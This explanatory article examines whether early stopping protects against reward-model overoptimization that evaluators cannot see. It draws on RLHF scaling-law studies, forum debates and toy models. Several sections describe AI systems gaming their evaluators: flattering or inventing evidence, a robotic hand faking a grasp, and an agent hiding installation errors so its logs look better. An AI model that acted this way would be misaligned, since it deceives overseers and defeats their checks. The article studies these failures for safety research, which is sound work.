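# Whether early stopping protects against overoptimization that evaluators cannot detect

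## What is early stopping, and what does it rely on?

Early stopping is a machine learning technique in which developers halt a model's training before its score peaks, or return to a version they saved earlier. They do this because training can continue to raise a model's score after it has begun to make the model worse. The technique is decades older than chatbots and works well in its original setting, but it depends on a person or test detecting that the model has become worse.

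People disagree about whether developers will notice when overoptimization makes an AI assistant trained on human approval worse. Optimists expect developers to see the decline and stop training. Critics reply that flattery, persuasive errors and deception earn high scores from the people and programs that evaluate the assistant, so the scores may not drop when its quality does. The two sides can easily misunderstand each other, because "evaluation" and "stopping" each have several meanings.

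### Training on a proxy

Developers of a chat assistant want its answers to be accurate, useful and safe. The assistant's *true quality* is how well its answers meet that standard, whether or not anyone can measure it. Training needs a number for every answer. Because true quality doesn't come with one, developers choose a measurable stand-in, called a *proxy*, and train the model to increase it.

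For chat assistants, the classic proxy comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the three steps OpenAI used to turn the language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a recipe that the RLHF Book, an online textbook, treats as canonical. First, about 40 contractors, called labelers, wrote sample answers, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. Next, the labelers ranked four to nine model answers to the same prompt, and the team trained a separate *reward model* to predict which answers people would rate highly. Finally, the assistant wrote answers, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the assistant to make high-scoring answers more likely.

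A reward model scores an answer to a prompt with a single number, r. Only differences between scores are meaningful. The predicted chance that a labeler prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), so if A scores one point higher, that chance is about 73%. InstructGPT's labelers agreed with each other about 73% of the time, and reward models matched the choices of labelers whose judgments they had not been trained on in about 70% of cases. Reward models therefore predict labelers' preferences fairly well, given how often people disagree. Developers now combine RLHF with other kinds of training, including reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can verify the answer, but RLHF still shapes the qualities that no program can check.

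In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) gave the name *overoptimization* to training on a proxy past the point where true quality starts to fall. It is a case of Goodhart's law, which the economist Charles Goodhart formulated for monetary policy. When a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure, because optimizing for it breaks the correlation that made it informative.

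Researchers usually measure how much pressure a proxy has come under by the *KL divergence* between the trained model and the starting model. This is the average, over answers y that the trained model writes, of the natural logarithm of π(y)/π₀(y), where π(y) is the answer's probability under the trained model and π₀(y) is its probability under the starting model. The unit is the nat. The KL divergence is zero if training has changed nothing, and about one nat if the trained model's answers are typically e (about 2.7) times as likely as they were at the start.

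Developers can also use the proxy without training the model. In *best-of-n* sampling, they draw n answers from the model and keep the one with the highest proxy score. The KL divergence depends only on n and equals log n − (n − 1)/n. Choosing the best of 4 answers gives a divergence of about 0.6 nats, the best of 64 about 3.2, and the best of 60,000 about 10. Stopping early here means using a smaller n, while in reinforcement learning it means choosing a *checkpoint*, a saved version of the model from one moment in training.

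### Stopping when the correct answers are known

Early stopping comes from supervised learning, where every training example has a correct answer. A network that trains too long on the same examples begins to overfit, meaning that it fits quirks of those examples and its error on new examples rises while its error on the training examples keeps falling. *Early Stopping* (Prechelt, 1998) describes the standard remedy. Developers set aside part of the data, say a third, as a validation set and never train on it. They measure the error on this set every few epochs (passes through the training data), and when the error rises, they stop training and return to the earlier weights.

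In real training runs, validation error rises and falls repeatedly. In one curve that Prechelt plotted, it passed through 16 local minima before severe overfitting began at about epoch 400, and the best place to stop was epoch 205. Practical rules therefore require more evidence than a single rise. For example, they stop training when the error exceeds its lowest value so far by some percentage, or when it rises over several successive intervals. Across 1,296 training runs, rules that stopped later reduced error on new data by about 4% on average, but training took about four times as long.

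All these rules rely on validation examples that have correct answers. The validation error therefore measures actual mistakes, and if the examples are representative, it is an unbiased estimate of the network's error in use. Prechelt warned that overfitting can go undetected because a validation set is finite, but this is a sampling problem that more examples reduce.

Researchers still routinely use this method. *Learning after Execution with Action-Specific Credit* (2026) concerns models that write code to draw figures, and each of its held-out items pairs a reference program with the image it produces. The researchers used 150 of these items to choose the checkpoint. They didn't use another 945 until after they had chosen, because the score used to select a checkpoint tends to overstate its performance.

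### When the held-out check is an opinion

A task like "write a kind but honest reply to this email" has no answer key. Developers can hold back prompts from training, but someone still has to judge the answers, so the held-out check measures that judge's opinion of their quality.

When Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT's supervised models to imitate the labelers' sample answers, the error on held-out samples began to worsen after one epoch. Prechelt's rule would have stopped training there. The team trained for 16 epochs instead, because reward-model scores and human preference ratings both kept improving, and selected the final models by reward-model score. This was sensible, because a sample answer is one good answer among many, and the team found that the reward model predicted human preferences better than the held-out error did. But the decision about when to stop now depended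 on a prediction of what a few dozen contractors would like.

Scoring by opinion, unlike scoring against an answer key, is vulnerable to overoptimization, which Lambert's *Over Optimization* distinguishes from overfitting. In overfitting, the training score and the held-out score measure the same task on different data. In overoptimization, the model improves on the proxy for both old and new prompts, but the proxy itself is flawed. Adding more held-out prompts does not help with this. If a judge prefers confident answers to correct ones, testing on ten thousand new prompts will only measure that preference more precisely.

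Developers can hold out preference data as well as prompts. Lambert describes an experiment that split a set of human preferences in half and trained a reward model on each half. It used the first model to train the assistant and the second to check it. After a while, gains on the first reward model no longer carried over to the second. This check exposes quirks that one reward model picked up from its half of the data, but it misses any preference that both halves share because the same sort of people supplied them.

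### The training evaluator, the stopping evaluator and true quality

The *training evaluator* is the person, reward model or judge whose scores the model learns to raise. The *stopping evaluator* is the person, test or judge whose scores developers use to decide when to stop training or which checkpoint to keep. One reward model can fill both roles. True quality is different from either evaluator's scores, and nobody can measure it directly.

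A toy calculation in *Critical-State RL* (2026) shows how the three can diverge. Training adjusts a single number θ to raise a surrogate score, 1 − e^−θ, which keeps rising but ever more slowly. The true score is the surrogate minus 0.15θ. It peaks at 0.565 around step 10 and falls to 0.449 by step 60. With a little measurement noise, a stopping rule applied to the true score halts at step 9 on average. The same rule applied to the surrogate halts at step 19, and only because the curve has become so flat that noise hides the remaining gains. The delay lowers the true score only slightly in this example, from 0.560 to 0.547, but that depends on the chosen numbers. If the surrogate kept climbing steeply, the rule would not halt at all.

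Outside toy models, developers have no true score to monitor, so the best they can do is check the model with a second evaluator. *ArGen* (2025) used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash as the training evaluator and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to evaluate the finished model separately. Claude's ratings also showed substantial gains in safety. Ouyang and colleagues hired labelers who had not contributed to the training data, and these labelers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the original labelers did. Both results are evidence that the model had not merely learned one evaluator's quirks, but they don't test for a *shared error*, a mistake that the training evaluator and the stopping evaluator both make in the same direction. For example, two language models may both overrate the same polished style, and so may two groups of contractors.

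Even a careful human rating can differ from true quality. InstructGPT's labelers had not written the prompts, so they could misread what the customer wanted. The team told them to put helpfulness first when labeling the training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, "since this is what we really care about".

Researchers studying overoptimization get around the problem by using a *gold judge*, a stronger evaluator that stands in for true quality and may itself be wrong. Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold judge and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. They acknowledged that their setup leaves out a further gap, between the labels and what people actually intend. In a post on the mathematics of Goodhart's law, OpenAI also acknowledged that human preferences can fail to measure what matters, and set the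 issue aside. The critics' case is largely about this gap between labels and intent.

### Stopping on a signal and stopping at a limit

Developers can stop training when an evaluator's scores fall or when the run reaches a limit set beforehand. Many set-ups combine the two. Prechelt stopped runs based on validation error, but he also capped every run at 3,000 epochs. Ouyang and colleagues ran the reinforcement learning stage of InstructGPT for a fixed 256,000 episodes, each with one prompt and one answer. Limits on KL divergence are also common, and in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) describe a divergence budget set in advance as the consensus recipe against overoptimization.

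In *EvalStop*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared stopping based on a separate evaluation score with stopping at a fixed point. They used a simulated computing platform where some RLHF runs overoptimize and others improve to the end. Their rule halts a run after the evaluation score falls twice in a row and keeps the best checkpoint. It caught 99% of the overoptimizing runs and wrongly halted 1.5% of the healthy ones. Halting every RLHF run at a fixed point caught all the overoptimizing runs but also cut short 64.5% of the healthy ones. However, the simulator makes the evaluation score fall whenever a run overoptimizes, so the experiment assumes that the evaluator can detect overoptimization and tests only how well the rule handles noise.

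Optimists and critics disagree mainly about stopping in response to a signal. A fixed limit takes effect whether or not anyone notices a decline, but someone has to choose it well.

### What "cannot detect" means

Critics speak of damage that evaluators cannot detect, and the phrase covers at least three situations.

Sometimes damage goes undetected because nobody has measured it, and another measurement helps only if someone thinks of it. Early InstructGPT models became worse than GPT-3 at several standard reading comprehension tests and at translating from French, which the InstructGPT team knew because it ran those tests. Mixing some of GPT-3's original training text back in largely repaired the losses but hardly changed the labelers' preferences, so their ratings alone would have given little hint of the problem. The team also began by asking labelers whether an output was "potentially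 harmful", but dropped the question because answering it took too much guesswork about how people would use the text. That left no score for potential harm in general, only for narrower proxies such as violent content.

In other cases the evaluator checks the right thing but has too few resources to judge it well. For example, the assistant may support a legal argument with a court ruling that does not exist. A labeler with three minutes per answer may miss an error that one with an hour and a legal database would catch. More time, expertise or assistance would reveal such damage, but developers would have to provide it at every checkpoint they examine.

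The hardest case is a fault that raises the evaluator's score because it looks like an improvement. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that was trained with human feedback and learned to appear to grasp a ball without actually grasping it. Lambert's example from language models is a long, confident answer that scores well but helps no more than a plain one.

These categories overlap. A second camera might have exposed the robotic hand, turning a convincing success into a failure the evaluator could find. Detection therefore depends on the time, tools and information the evaluator has when developers decide whether to stop. An evaluator *cannot detect* a given kind of damage if, under those conditions, its scores do not fall as the damage grows.

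How well early stopping works against undetected damage depends heavily on whether the damage leaves the score unchanged or raises it. Damage that the evaluator does not measure is usually a side effect, and training has no particular tendency to increase it. Damage that the training evaluator scores as improvement earns reward, so training produces more of it. If the stopping evaluator shares the error, the decline in the model does not trigger a stop, and a rule that keeps the highest-scoring checkpoint can select the more damaged model.

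## Why do optimists expect developers to stop in time?

Optimists accept that overoptimization happens but expect developers to stop before it does much harm. Their argument has five premises:

1. As training on a proxy proceeds, true quality rises before it falls.
2. The fall is gradual, so a developer who stops somewhat late loses little.
3. Someone checks quality separately from the proxy.
4. Training does not push the model to do well on that check, so the check stays informative.
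5. Developers have good reason to act on the result.

If all five premises hold, developers can find and keep a checkpoint close to the best one. Researchers have measured the rise and fall in experiments. The case for the other premises comes partly from reported practice and partly from internet forum debates.

### The rise and fall in human ratings

An early measurement came from OpenAI. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used RLHF to train language models to summarize Reddit posts. The sample answers were summaries by the people who wrote the posts.

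The team limited how far the summarizer moved from its starting point by subtracting a *KL penalty* from its reward. The full reward for a summary y was r(y) − λ log[π(y)/π₀(y)], where r(y) is the reward model's score, π and π₀ are the current and starting summarizers, and the logarithm averages to the KL divergence. A large λ keeps the summarizer close to its starting point, while a small λ lets it move further to get a high score.

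Labelers compared human-written summaries with those from several summarizers, each trained with a different value of λ against an early reward model with 1.3 billion parameters. According to the labelers, light optimization improved the summaries, but heavier optimization made them worse, even though the reward model predicted further gains. Eventually the reward model's predictions became anti-correlated with the labelers' preferences.

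One of the overoptimized summarizers had a KL divergence of 250 nats from its starting model. The project's two final summarizers, trained against later reward models, had diverged by only 14 and 18 nats. Labelers preferred the smaller final model's summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time.

Stiennon and colleagues also tested ROUGE, an older automatic metric that counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a human-written one. They drew up to 2,048 summaries per post and kept the one with the highest score. Human preference peaked sooner, and at a much lower level, when they selected by ROUGE than when they selected by a reward model. A better proxy therefore lets developers optimize further before they have to stop.

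In these experiments, labelers saw the decline that the reward model missed, and optimists expect the same in general. However, the labelers' preferences were also the measure of quality, so the experiments could not reveal mistakes in those preferences.

### Two curves and their peaks

Human ratings cost too much to trace the curve in detail, so Gao and colleagues replaced the labelers with their gold judge. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the one it scored higher as better. The team set aside 10% of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy and tracked the gold judge's scores.

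The gold score rose and then fell, both with best-of-n sampling and with reinforcement learning. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and let R(d) be the gain in gold score. The curves that fit best were:

- for best-of-n, R(d) = d(α − βd)
- for reinforcement learning, R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. Roughly, α measures how much the gold score gains as the model moves away from its starting point, and β measures how much the proxy's flaws reduce that gain. In reinforcement learning, larger reward models had a smaller β, so the gold score peaks later and higher. The team chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results only up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, and it then accurately predicted results up to n = 60,000. They warned that the reinforcement learning formula probably fails very close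 to the start, where its slope is infinite.

Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β) and the gain there is α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β log d, so the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1) and the gain there is β times that distance.

For example, if α = 1 and β = 0.2 for best-of-n, the gain peaks at 1.25 standard deviations of the gold score when d = 2.5, or 6.25 nats, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 answers. The gain returns to zero at d = 5, or 25 nats, but a developer would have to draw about 200 billion answers to get there. Reinforcement learning can reach that distance much more easily. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, its gain peaks at 1.36 when d is about 2.72, or 7.4 nats, and returns to zero at about 55 nats.

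### How much a late stop costs

The same formulas show how precisely developers need to time the stop. A developer who stops at c times the best value of d gets a fraction of the peak gain equal to 2c − c² for best-of-n and c(1 − log c) for reinforcement learning, whatever the values of α and β.

| KL divergence at the stop | Gain kept with best-of-n | Gain kept with reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
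| Half the best value | 91% | 95% |
| The best value | 100% | 100% |
| Twice the best value | 83% | 92% |
| Four times the best value | 0% | 61% |

In reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, Gao and colleagues found that KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. A developer who trains about 40% past the best stopping point doubles the KL divergence but keeps 92% of the peak gain. Stopping too early by the same factor loses even less. This is good evidence that performance falls gradually after the peak, at least when the evaluator can detect the decline.

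The smooth curves are averages over many prompts, and results for single prompts are much noisier. For example, one test prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The proxy ranked "A sponge" first among 10 answers, but among 100 it ranked a description of a tornado first, which the gold judge scored far lower. Among 30,000, the proxy's top answer was about a pothole, and the gold judge scored it slightly higher than the sponge. Developers therefore need to test many prompts at each checkpoint to find the peak.

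Gao and colleagues also explained why quality might rise first and fall later. Suppose the proxy score equals the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise. Selecting for a high proxy score then partly selects for lucky noise, which slows the rise in the expected gold score but never reverses it. If the noise varies as much as the gold score does, each extra point on the proxy brings an expected half-point gain in the gold score. The team attributed the later fall mainly to answers unlike those the reward model had learned from, which it scored unreliably.

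Optimists also have some evidence that larger models do not overoptimize sooner. A language model with 6 billion parameters reached its peak at almost the same KL divergence as the one with 1.2 billion. But the team compared only these two sizes and considered both models too weak to manipulate a proxy actively. They warned that their curves might not hold for models that could.

### Penalties, fresh labels and newer results

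Instead of stopping early, developers can use a KL penalty throughout training. Gao and colleagues varied the penalty's strength and found that this didn't change the gold score at a given KL divergence. The penalty made the gold score level off earlier, much as early stopping would. At the same KL divergence, it also raised the proxy score, which widened the gap between the proxy and gold scores. The team cautioned that these results might depend on their training settings. If the results hold more widely, a developer who can find the gold score's peak loses nothing by stopping there instead of using a penalty.

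After stopping, developers can also keep improving the model by collecting new preferences on its current answers, training a new reward model and continuing. Gao and colleagues calculated that k rounds add βd log k to the gold score, under the simplifying assumptions that α and β stay constant and that distances d add up across rounds. Two rounds would therefore double both the best distance and the peak gain. The gain cannot keep growing indefinitely with more rounds, because the formula must fail once each round becomes short enough.

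*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) later found a similar rise and fall in methods that fit a language model to preference data without training a separate reward model. The paper used GPT-4's preferences as the gold judge and found that the reinforcement learning formula also fit these methods. However, a quadratic in d, which the earlier team had used for best-of-n, fit about as well, so the rise and fall is better established than the exact formula.

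Aouad and colleagues revisited the question in 2026 using a gold judge of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the highest achievable gold score grows very slowly with the amount of preference data, in proportion to the square root of its logarithm. Their theory implies that the useful KL divergence grows in proportion to the logarithm, so multiplying the number of comparisons by 500 would add only about 6 nats. More labels postpone the peak, but developers will still need to know when to stop. The experiments used best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled answers that approximates reinforcement learning, with no human raters, so they don't show where the peak falls in a real training run.

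### Checking quality separately

To stop before quality falls, developers need some measure of quality other than the score they are training on. According to OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*, the company's researchers train on a reward model's predictions but also track the true objective, which those predictions stand in for. In tasks such as summarization, they could typically use reinforcement learning to reach a KL divergence of about 10 nats from the original model before the true objective began to fall.

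Developers can also check the people who provide the ratings. In an earlier summarization project, labelers had approved summaries that the researchers considered fairly poor, so Stiennon and colleagues gave their labelers detailed instructions, answered questions in a shared chat room and monitored agreement throughout. On a test set, labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. The researchers were able to notice the problem because they could judge short summaries well themselves.

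### Why a separate check might stay informative

One commenter worried that Goodhart's law would undermine the separate check as well as the proxy. The comment was on a 2022 forum post by LawrenceC about shard theory, a research program on how rewards shape an AI system's values. The commenter guessed that developers would stop when a second proxy was high, which would effectively select for the sum of the two proxies.

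Alex Turner, who started the program with Quintin Pope, disagreed. He argued that stopping according to a separate criterion is very different from adding that criterion to the reward. He first wrote that the two were "not at all similar", then softened this to say they seemed extremely dissimilar in many ways.

His reason concerns *gradients*, which determine how training changes each of a model's parameters to raise its reward. Suppose a second evaluator overrates answers with many citations. If developers add its score to the reward, the gradients push the model to cite more, and each update can exploit the flaw further. If developers instead use the score only to decide when to stop, the first evaluator alone determines the updates, so nothing in training teaches the model to exploit the second evaluator's flaw.

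Turner also doubted that a stopping rule could select strongly for anything. He imagined training 12 copies of a model from different random starting points, on a task that rewards making people smile, and then choosing among them. Information theory limits how strongly such a choice can select. Picking at random from k checkpoints selects each with probability 1/k. Picking by score can raise that probability to at most 1, a factor of k, so the KL divergence between the two ways of choosing is at most log k, or about 2.5 nats for 12 checkpoints and 4.6 nats for 100.

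If a trait is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, K nats of selection can raise its average by at most σ√(2K), according to an inequality that Aouad and colleagues use in their proofs. Choosing among 12 checkpoints can therefore shift the trait by at most about 2.2 times its standard deviation across the checkpoints. Reinforcement learning has far more influence, because the 10 nats that OpenAI reported apply to every answer the model writes, whereas the developer chooses a checkpoint only once.

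The limit protects the check less well when developers reuse the check. If they adjust the training method ten times and choose among 12 candidates each time, they can apply up to 25 nats of selection in total. The limit also covers only the selection pressure that the stopping rule adds, so it gives no protection when training already rewards an error that both evaluators share.

Another participant in the discussion proposed an experiment based on Gao and colleagues' work. Researchers would train two reward models on different samples of the gold judge's preferences, then use one as the proxy for training and the other to decide when to stop. This resembles the split-data check Lambert describes. The experiment would show how well a separate check works when its errors are at least partly independent of the proxy's.

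### How much harm biased ratings do

Some optimists also expect the raters' mistakes to do only limited damage. Zack M. Davis explores this view in *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players* (2024), a dialogue between an optimist named Simplicia and a pessimist named Doomimir. Doomimir argues that because people sometimes reward actions that merely look good, training would favor a model that works out how to earn approval over one that adopts the goals its developers intended.

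Simplicia finds this plausible as philosophy but doubts that it fits the evidence. She points out that neural networks can learn to recognize handwritten digits even when the training data contain twenty noisy labels for every correct one, as long as the correct label is at least slightly more common than any wrong one. She suggests that, by analogy, biased human ratings should make an AI system perform slightly worse, not cause a disaster.

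In the digit experiment, if the twenty noisy labels are spread at random over all ten digits, each digit gets about two, so the correct digit has about three in total and still leads. The noise does little harm because the errors are scattered. If most raters made the same mistake, a wrong label would lead and the network would learn it. Simplicia's example therefore supports optimism about scattered errors much more than about biases that raters share. She isn't sure whether to trust the experiment or Doomimir's thought experiment.

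Simplicia also argues that developers can find and correct bad training. Her example is a video game agent trained to collect a coin at the right-hand edge of each level. When the coin was elsewhere, the agent still went right, because going right had always led to the coin during training. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of training episodes was enough to teach the intended behavior. In her view, it is usually clear afterwards how training encouraged a fault, and a mismatch between what developers wanted and what they got has to show up in behavior under some conditions. She asks Doomimir to set aside systems that deliberately feign good behavior.

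Early stopping relies on Simplicia's claim in the dialogue that faults show up in behavior, and developers need those faults to show up under test conditions. She does not propose early stopping as a remedy herself, and the dialogue is about whether training can produce good behavior at all.

### Why developers would act

Once a check reveals a decline, the developer can easily return to an earlier checkpoint, because it is already saved. Halting a run can also save money. Stiennon and colleagues needed about 320 GPU-days, or one graphics processor running for 320 days, to train their larger summarizer with reinforcement learning. Training that overoptimizes uses computing time and makes the product worse.

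Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, made a broader argument about developers' motives in the discussion of shard theory. LawrenceC had argued that reinforcement learning selects for systems that achieve high reward, and that training on more kinds of tasks should increasingly favor systems that pursue reward directly. Byrnes replied that this describes a single training run, while programmers act as an "outer loop" around it. He argued that programmers don't want a system that games its reward, so they will choose the training method and the model's design to keep the run from producing one. Early stopping is one of the simplest ways to do this.

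LawrenceC called this a decent objection, though he still thought reward gaming was quite likely by default. In his own argument, Byrnes expected programmers to prevent the problem, at least if doing so was straightforward and they could get feedback.

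## What happens to the stopping point when the evaluator cannot see the damage?

Critics mostly accept that quality rises and then falls during training, but they doubt that the stopping evaluator's score will also fall. Training makes a model do more of whatever the training evaluator overrates. If the stopping evaluator overrates the same things, its score can keep rising even as quality falls, and nothing triggers a stop.

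The stopping evaluator's score equals true quality plus the evaluator's error, so the score drops only when quality falls by more than the error grows. Suppose an assistant starts inventing evidence between two checkpoints. True quality drops by 3 points, but the invented evidence raises the evaluator's error by 4. The score rises by 1, and developers keep the worse checkpoint.

This objection is compatible with Turner's point that training doesn't teach a model to exploit flaws peculiar to the stopping evaluator. Suppose the training evaluator overrates long answers and invented evidence, while the stopping evaluator overrates invented evidence and tables. Training gives the model no reason to add tables, and the stopping evaluator marks down the padding that training encourages. But both evaluators overrate the invented evidence. How strong the objection is therefore depends on how much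 the two evaluators' errors overlap. Researchers have measured this kind of overlap in experiments with automated judges.

### Why nobody might notice

In *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, Doomimir asks whether Simplicia could have predicted the coin-collecting agent's failure, and says that developers of very powerful systems will have to predict such failures. A developer choosing a stopping test already faces a mild version of this problem. Moving the coin reveals that the agent is merely going right, but the developer has to suspect this before they think of moving the coin.

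The argument continued in the comments on the dialogue, where participants wrote in the two characters' voices. Simplicia's side cited the rise and fall that Stiennon and colleagues had measured in human ratings as evidence that developers can study overoptimization while the systems are still weak, and that their cycle of building, testing and fixing had not failed yet. A reply in Doomimir's voice asked how she could know that. When the cycle fails because nobody observes a problem, the developers have no reason to start fixing.

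Raters could, for example, reward a popular falsehood because neither they nor the developers know the subject, or reward detailed citations that nobody has time to check. They also score advice as soon as they read it, so they could approve a choice like putting lead in gasoline, which worked well at first but did its harm over decades.

The same reply included an objection to the evidence itself. Stiennon and colleagues detected the decline by asking people which summaries they preferred, and rater preference is the measure critics distrust.

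Critics also have a reason to expect the surviving faults to be subtle. Simplicia's side had asked why GPT-4 didn't threaten or bribe its raters if training favored gaming them. The commenter answered that tricking people is an easier way to get high ratings, and recalled a Boy Scout exercise in which participants had to talk a partner into opening a closed fist. Threats and empty promises failed. Two people succeeded, one by handing over a dollar and the other by convincing his partner that the exercise had ended. This is only an anecdote, but the general point is sound. Ratings discourage the faults that raters recognize, so the remaining faults are disproportionately ones that raters miss.

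Another exchange concerned Simplicia's point that neural networks tolerate noisy labels. A critic noted that the experimenters had always kept the correct label at least as common as any wrong one. When one wrong label became equally common, accuracy fell from nearly 90% to about 50%. An opponent replied that accuracy had barely fallen before then, which counts against the idea that predictable errors do steadily more harm. Both observations fit a threshold at the point where a wrong label becomes as common as the correct one.

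The reply in Doomimir's voice suggested that researchers could test a claim about failures that nobody notices by grading a model with something better than the labels it learned from. For example, they can train it on a weak model's labels for questions that people can answer correctly, so that people can catch errors the weak model misses.

### How a blind spot moves the stopping point

A toy model shows how much a partial blind spot matters. In the model, true quality is αd − βd², where d is the square root of the KL divergence, αd is the benefit of optimization, and βd² is the damage. Gao and colleagues fitted this curve to best-of-n sampling.

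Suppose the stopping evaluator sees all the benefit but misses a share s of the damage. Its score is αd − (1 − s)βd². The score peaks where its slope, α − 2(1 − s)βd, is zero, so developers stop at d = α/(2β(1 − s)). True quality at that point is (α²/4β)(1 − 2s)/(1 − s)².

With α = 4 and β = 1, the results are:

| Share of damage missed | Stopping point d | Evaluator's score there | True quality there |
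|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.2 | 2.5 | 5 | 3.75 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 16 | −32 |
| 1 | Never stops | Rises without limit | Falls without limit |

Developers lose little of the possible gain when the evaluator misses only a small share of the damage. If it misses a share s, they lose (s/(1 − s))² of the best possible gain, which is about 1% when s is 10% and about 6% when s is 20%. This supports the optimists' view that an evaluator can be quite imperfect and still be useful for deciding when to stop.

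The loss then grows quickly as the evaluator misses more of the damage. If it misses a third, a quarter of the gain from training is lost. If it misses half, the model ends up no better than before training, and if it misses more than half, the model ends up worse. The evaluator's score at the stopping point keeps rising as it misses more, so a developer who compared two stopping evaluators by the scores of the models they selected would prefer the one that misses more.

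These results assume that the evaluator sees the benefits in full. If it missed half the benefit as well as half the damage, its score would always be half of true quality, and both would peak at the same point. Stopping at the score's peak is too late only if the evaluator misses a larger share of the damage than of the benefit.

The model also assumes that the evaluator always misses the same share of the damage, but in practice damage may become easier to see as it grows. Suppose the evaluator misses half of it until d = 3 and then recognizes all of it. Its score drops from 7.5 to 3, and a developer who stops there keeps a true quality of 3, or three-quarters of the best possible gain. The developer can also rescore the saved checkpoints, counting all the damage, and return to d = 2. But if further training makes the trained system more persuasive, the evaluator may miss a larger share,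 and the stopping point would then come later.

The amount of damage an evaluator can miss before early stopping fails also depends on the shape of the curve. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues fitted d(α − β log d). With α = 1 and β = 0.5, early stopping keeps 82% of the best gain if the evaluator misses 20% of the loss term, and none of it if the evaluator misses a third. The threshold of one half is therefore specific to the quadratic curve, and other curves can have a lower one.

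Developers may also be unable to optimize far enough to reach the evaluator's preferred stopping point. In the table, an evaluator who misses three-quarters of the damage would stop at d = 8, or 64 nats. Best-of-n sampling would need about 10²⁸ answers to get there. Reinforcement learning can go that far; Stiennon and colleagues' summarizer reached 250 nats.

The table covers evaluators that overlook damage. An evaluator that mistakes damage for improvement has an s above 1, and the score it gives rises more and more steeply as the model gets worse.

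### When evaluators see only part of what happened

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) proves a related result without assuming any particular curve. It studies RLHF when evaluators see only part of what the system does. For example, a person may read the log of a software installation without seeing the commands that produced it. The person forms a belief about what probably happened and tends to choose the behavior with the higher expected reward under that belief.

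Standard RLHF treats the evaluator's choices as if the evaluator had seen everything, so it learns to score behavior by how good it looks. Let J be the average total reward a system really earns, and J_obs the average it appears to earn. With unlimited comparisons, and if the same events always produce the same observations, RLHF favors the system with the highest J_obs.

An evaluator can overrate some outcomes and underrate others. Let E⁺ be the average amount of overrating and E⁻ the average amount of underrating, so that J_obs − J = E⁺ − E⁻. Lang and colleagues define two failures by comparison with a system that is truly optimal:

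- In *deceptive inflation*, E⁺ is higher and J_obs is higher. The system looks better partly because the evaluator overrates it more.
- In *overjustification*, E⁻ is lower and J is lower. The system corrects an unfairly low opinion of its work, but does worse work as a result.

Suppose RLHF favors a system that is not truly optimal, and the truly optimal system does not look best. Switching from the truly optimal system to the favored one then raises J_obs and lowers J. J_obs − J therefore increases, so E⁺ must rise, E⁻ must fall, or both. This means the favored system shows at least one of the two failures.

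In the podcast episode *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, Emmons, who co-wrote the paper, compared these failures to a child cleaning the house. Sweeping dirt under the couch is deceptive inflation, because it makes the house look cleaner than it is. The child overjustifies by repeatedly carrying the broom past parents who are watching television, which shows them that the child is working but slows the cleaning and interrupts their program. Emmons added that the definition of deceptive inflation doesn't require the system to model the evaluator's beliefs. Trial and error can lead it to whatever behavior earns approval.

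In one of the paper's examples, a system installs graphics drivers and then tries to install CUDA, a software package that needs them. Installing the drivers earns 1 point. If CUDA then installs successfully, the total is 11. If it fails and the log shows the error, the total is −4. The system can also suppress error messages. If it hides a failure this way, the total drops another point to −5, because the evaluator dislikes not being told.

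Suppose the installation succeeds half the time. A system that logs errors averages (11 − 4)/2 = 3.5 points, and the evaluator's estimate is accurate. A system that hides errors averages (11 − 5)/2 = 3 points. When its installation fails, the log shows only the drivers, so the evaluator can't tell whether the system hid a failure, worth −5, or stopped after installing the drivers, worth 1. If the evaluator considers these equally likely, the estimated score for a hidden failure is −2, and the system appears to average (11 − 2)/2 = 4.5 points. Hiding errors therefore lowers the true average by 0.5 and raises the apparent average by 1.

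With these numbers, RLHF favors hiding errors unless the evaluator believes there is more than a 5/6 chance (about 83%) that a missing message conceals a failure. But too much suspicion can backfire. Suppose the installation succeeds only 10% of the time, so the best choice is to stop after the drivers and earn 1 point. An evaluator who is 90% sure that a missing message conceals a failure would score that choice at −4.4. Attempting the installation with full logging earns −2.5 on average, but the evaluator can see what happened, so RLHF favors it, which is called overjustification.

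In the example with even odds, suppose the system gradually learns to hide errors and does so in a fraction q of its attempts. Its true average is 3.5 − 0.5q, while its apparent average is 3.5 + q. As q rises from zero, quality falls, but the score given by any evaluator reading the same logs rises. A rule that keeps the highest-scoring checkpoint therefore selects q = 1, where the true average is lowest. A stopping evaluator who also reads the commands would see the decline immediately, so the evaluators make the same error here because they have the same information.

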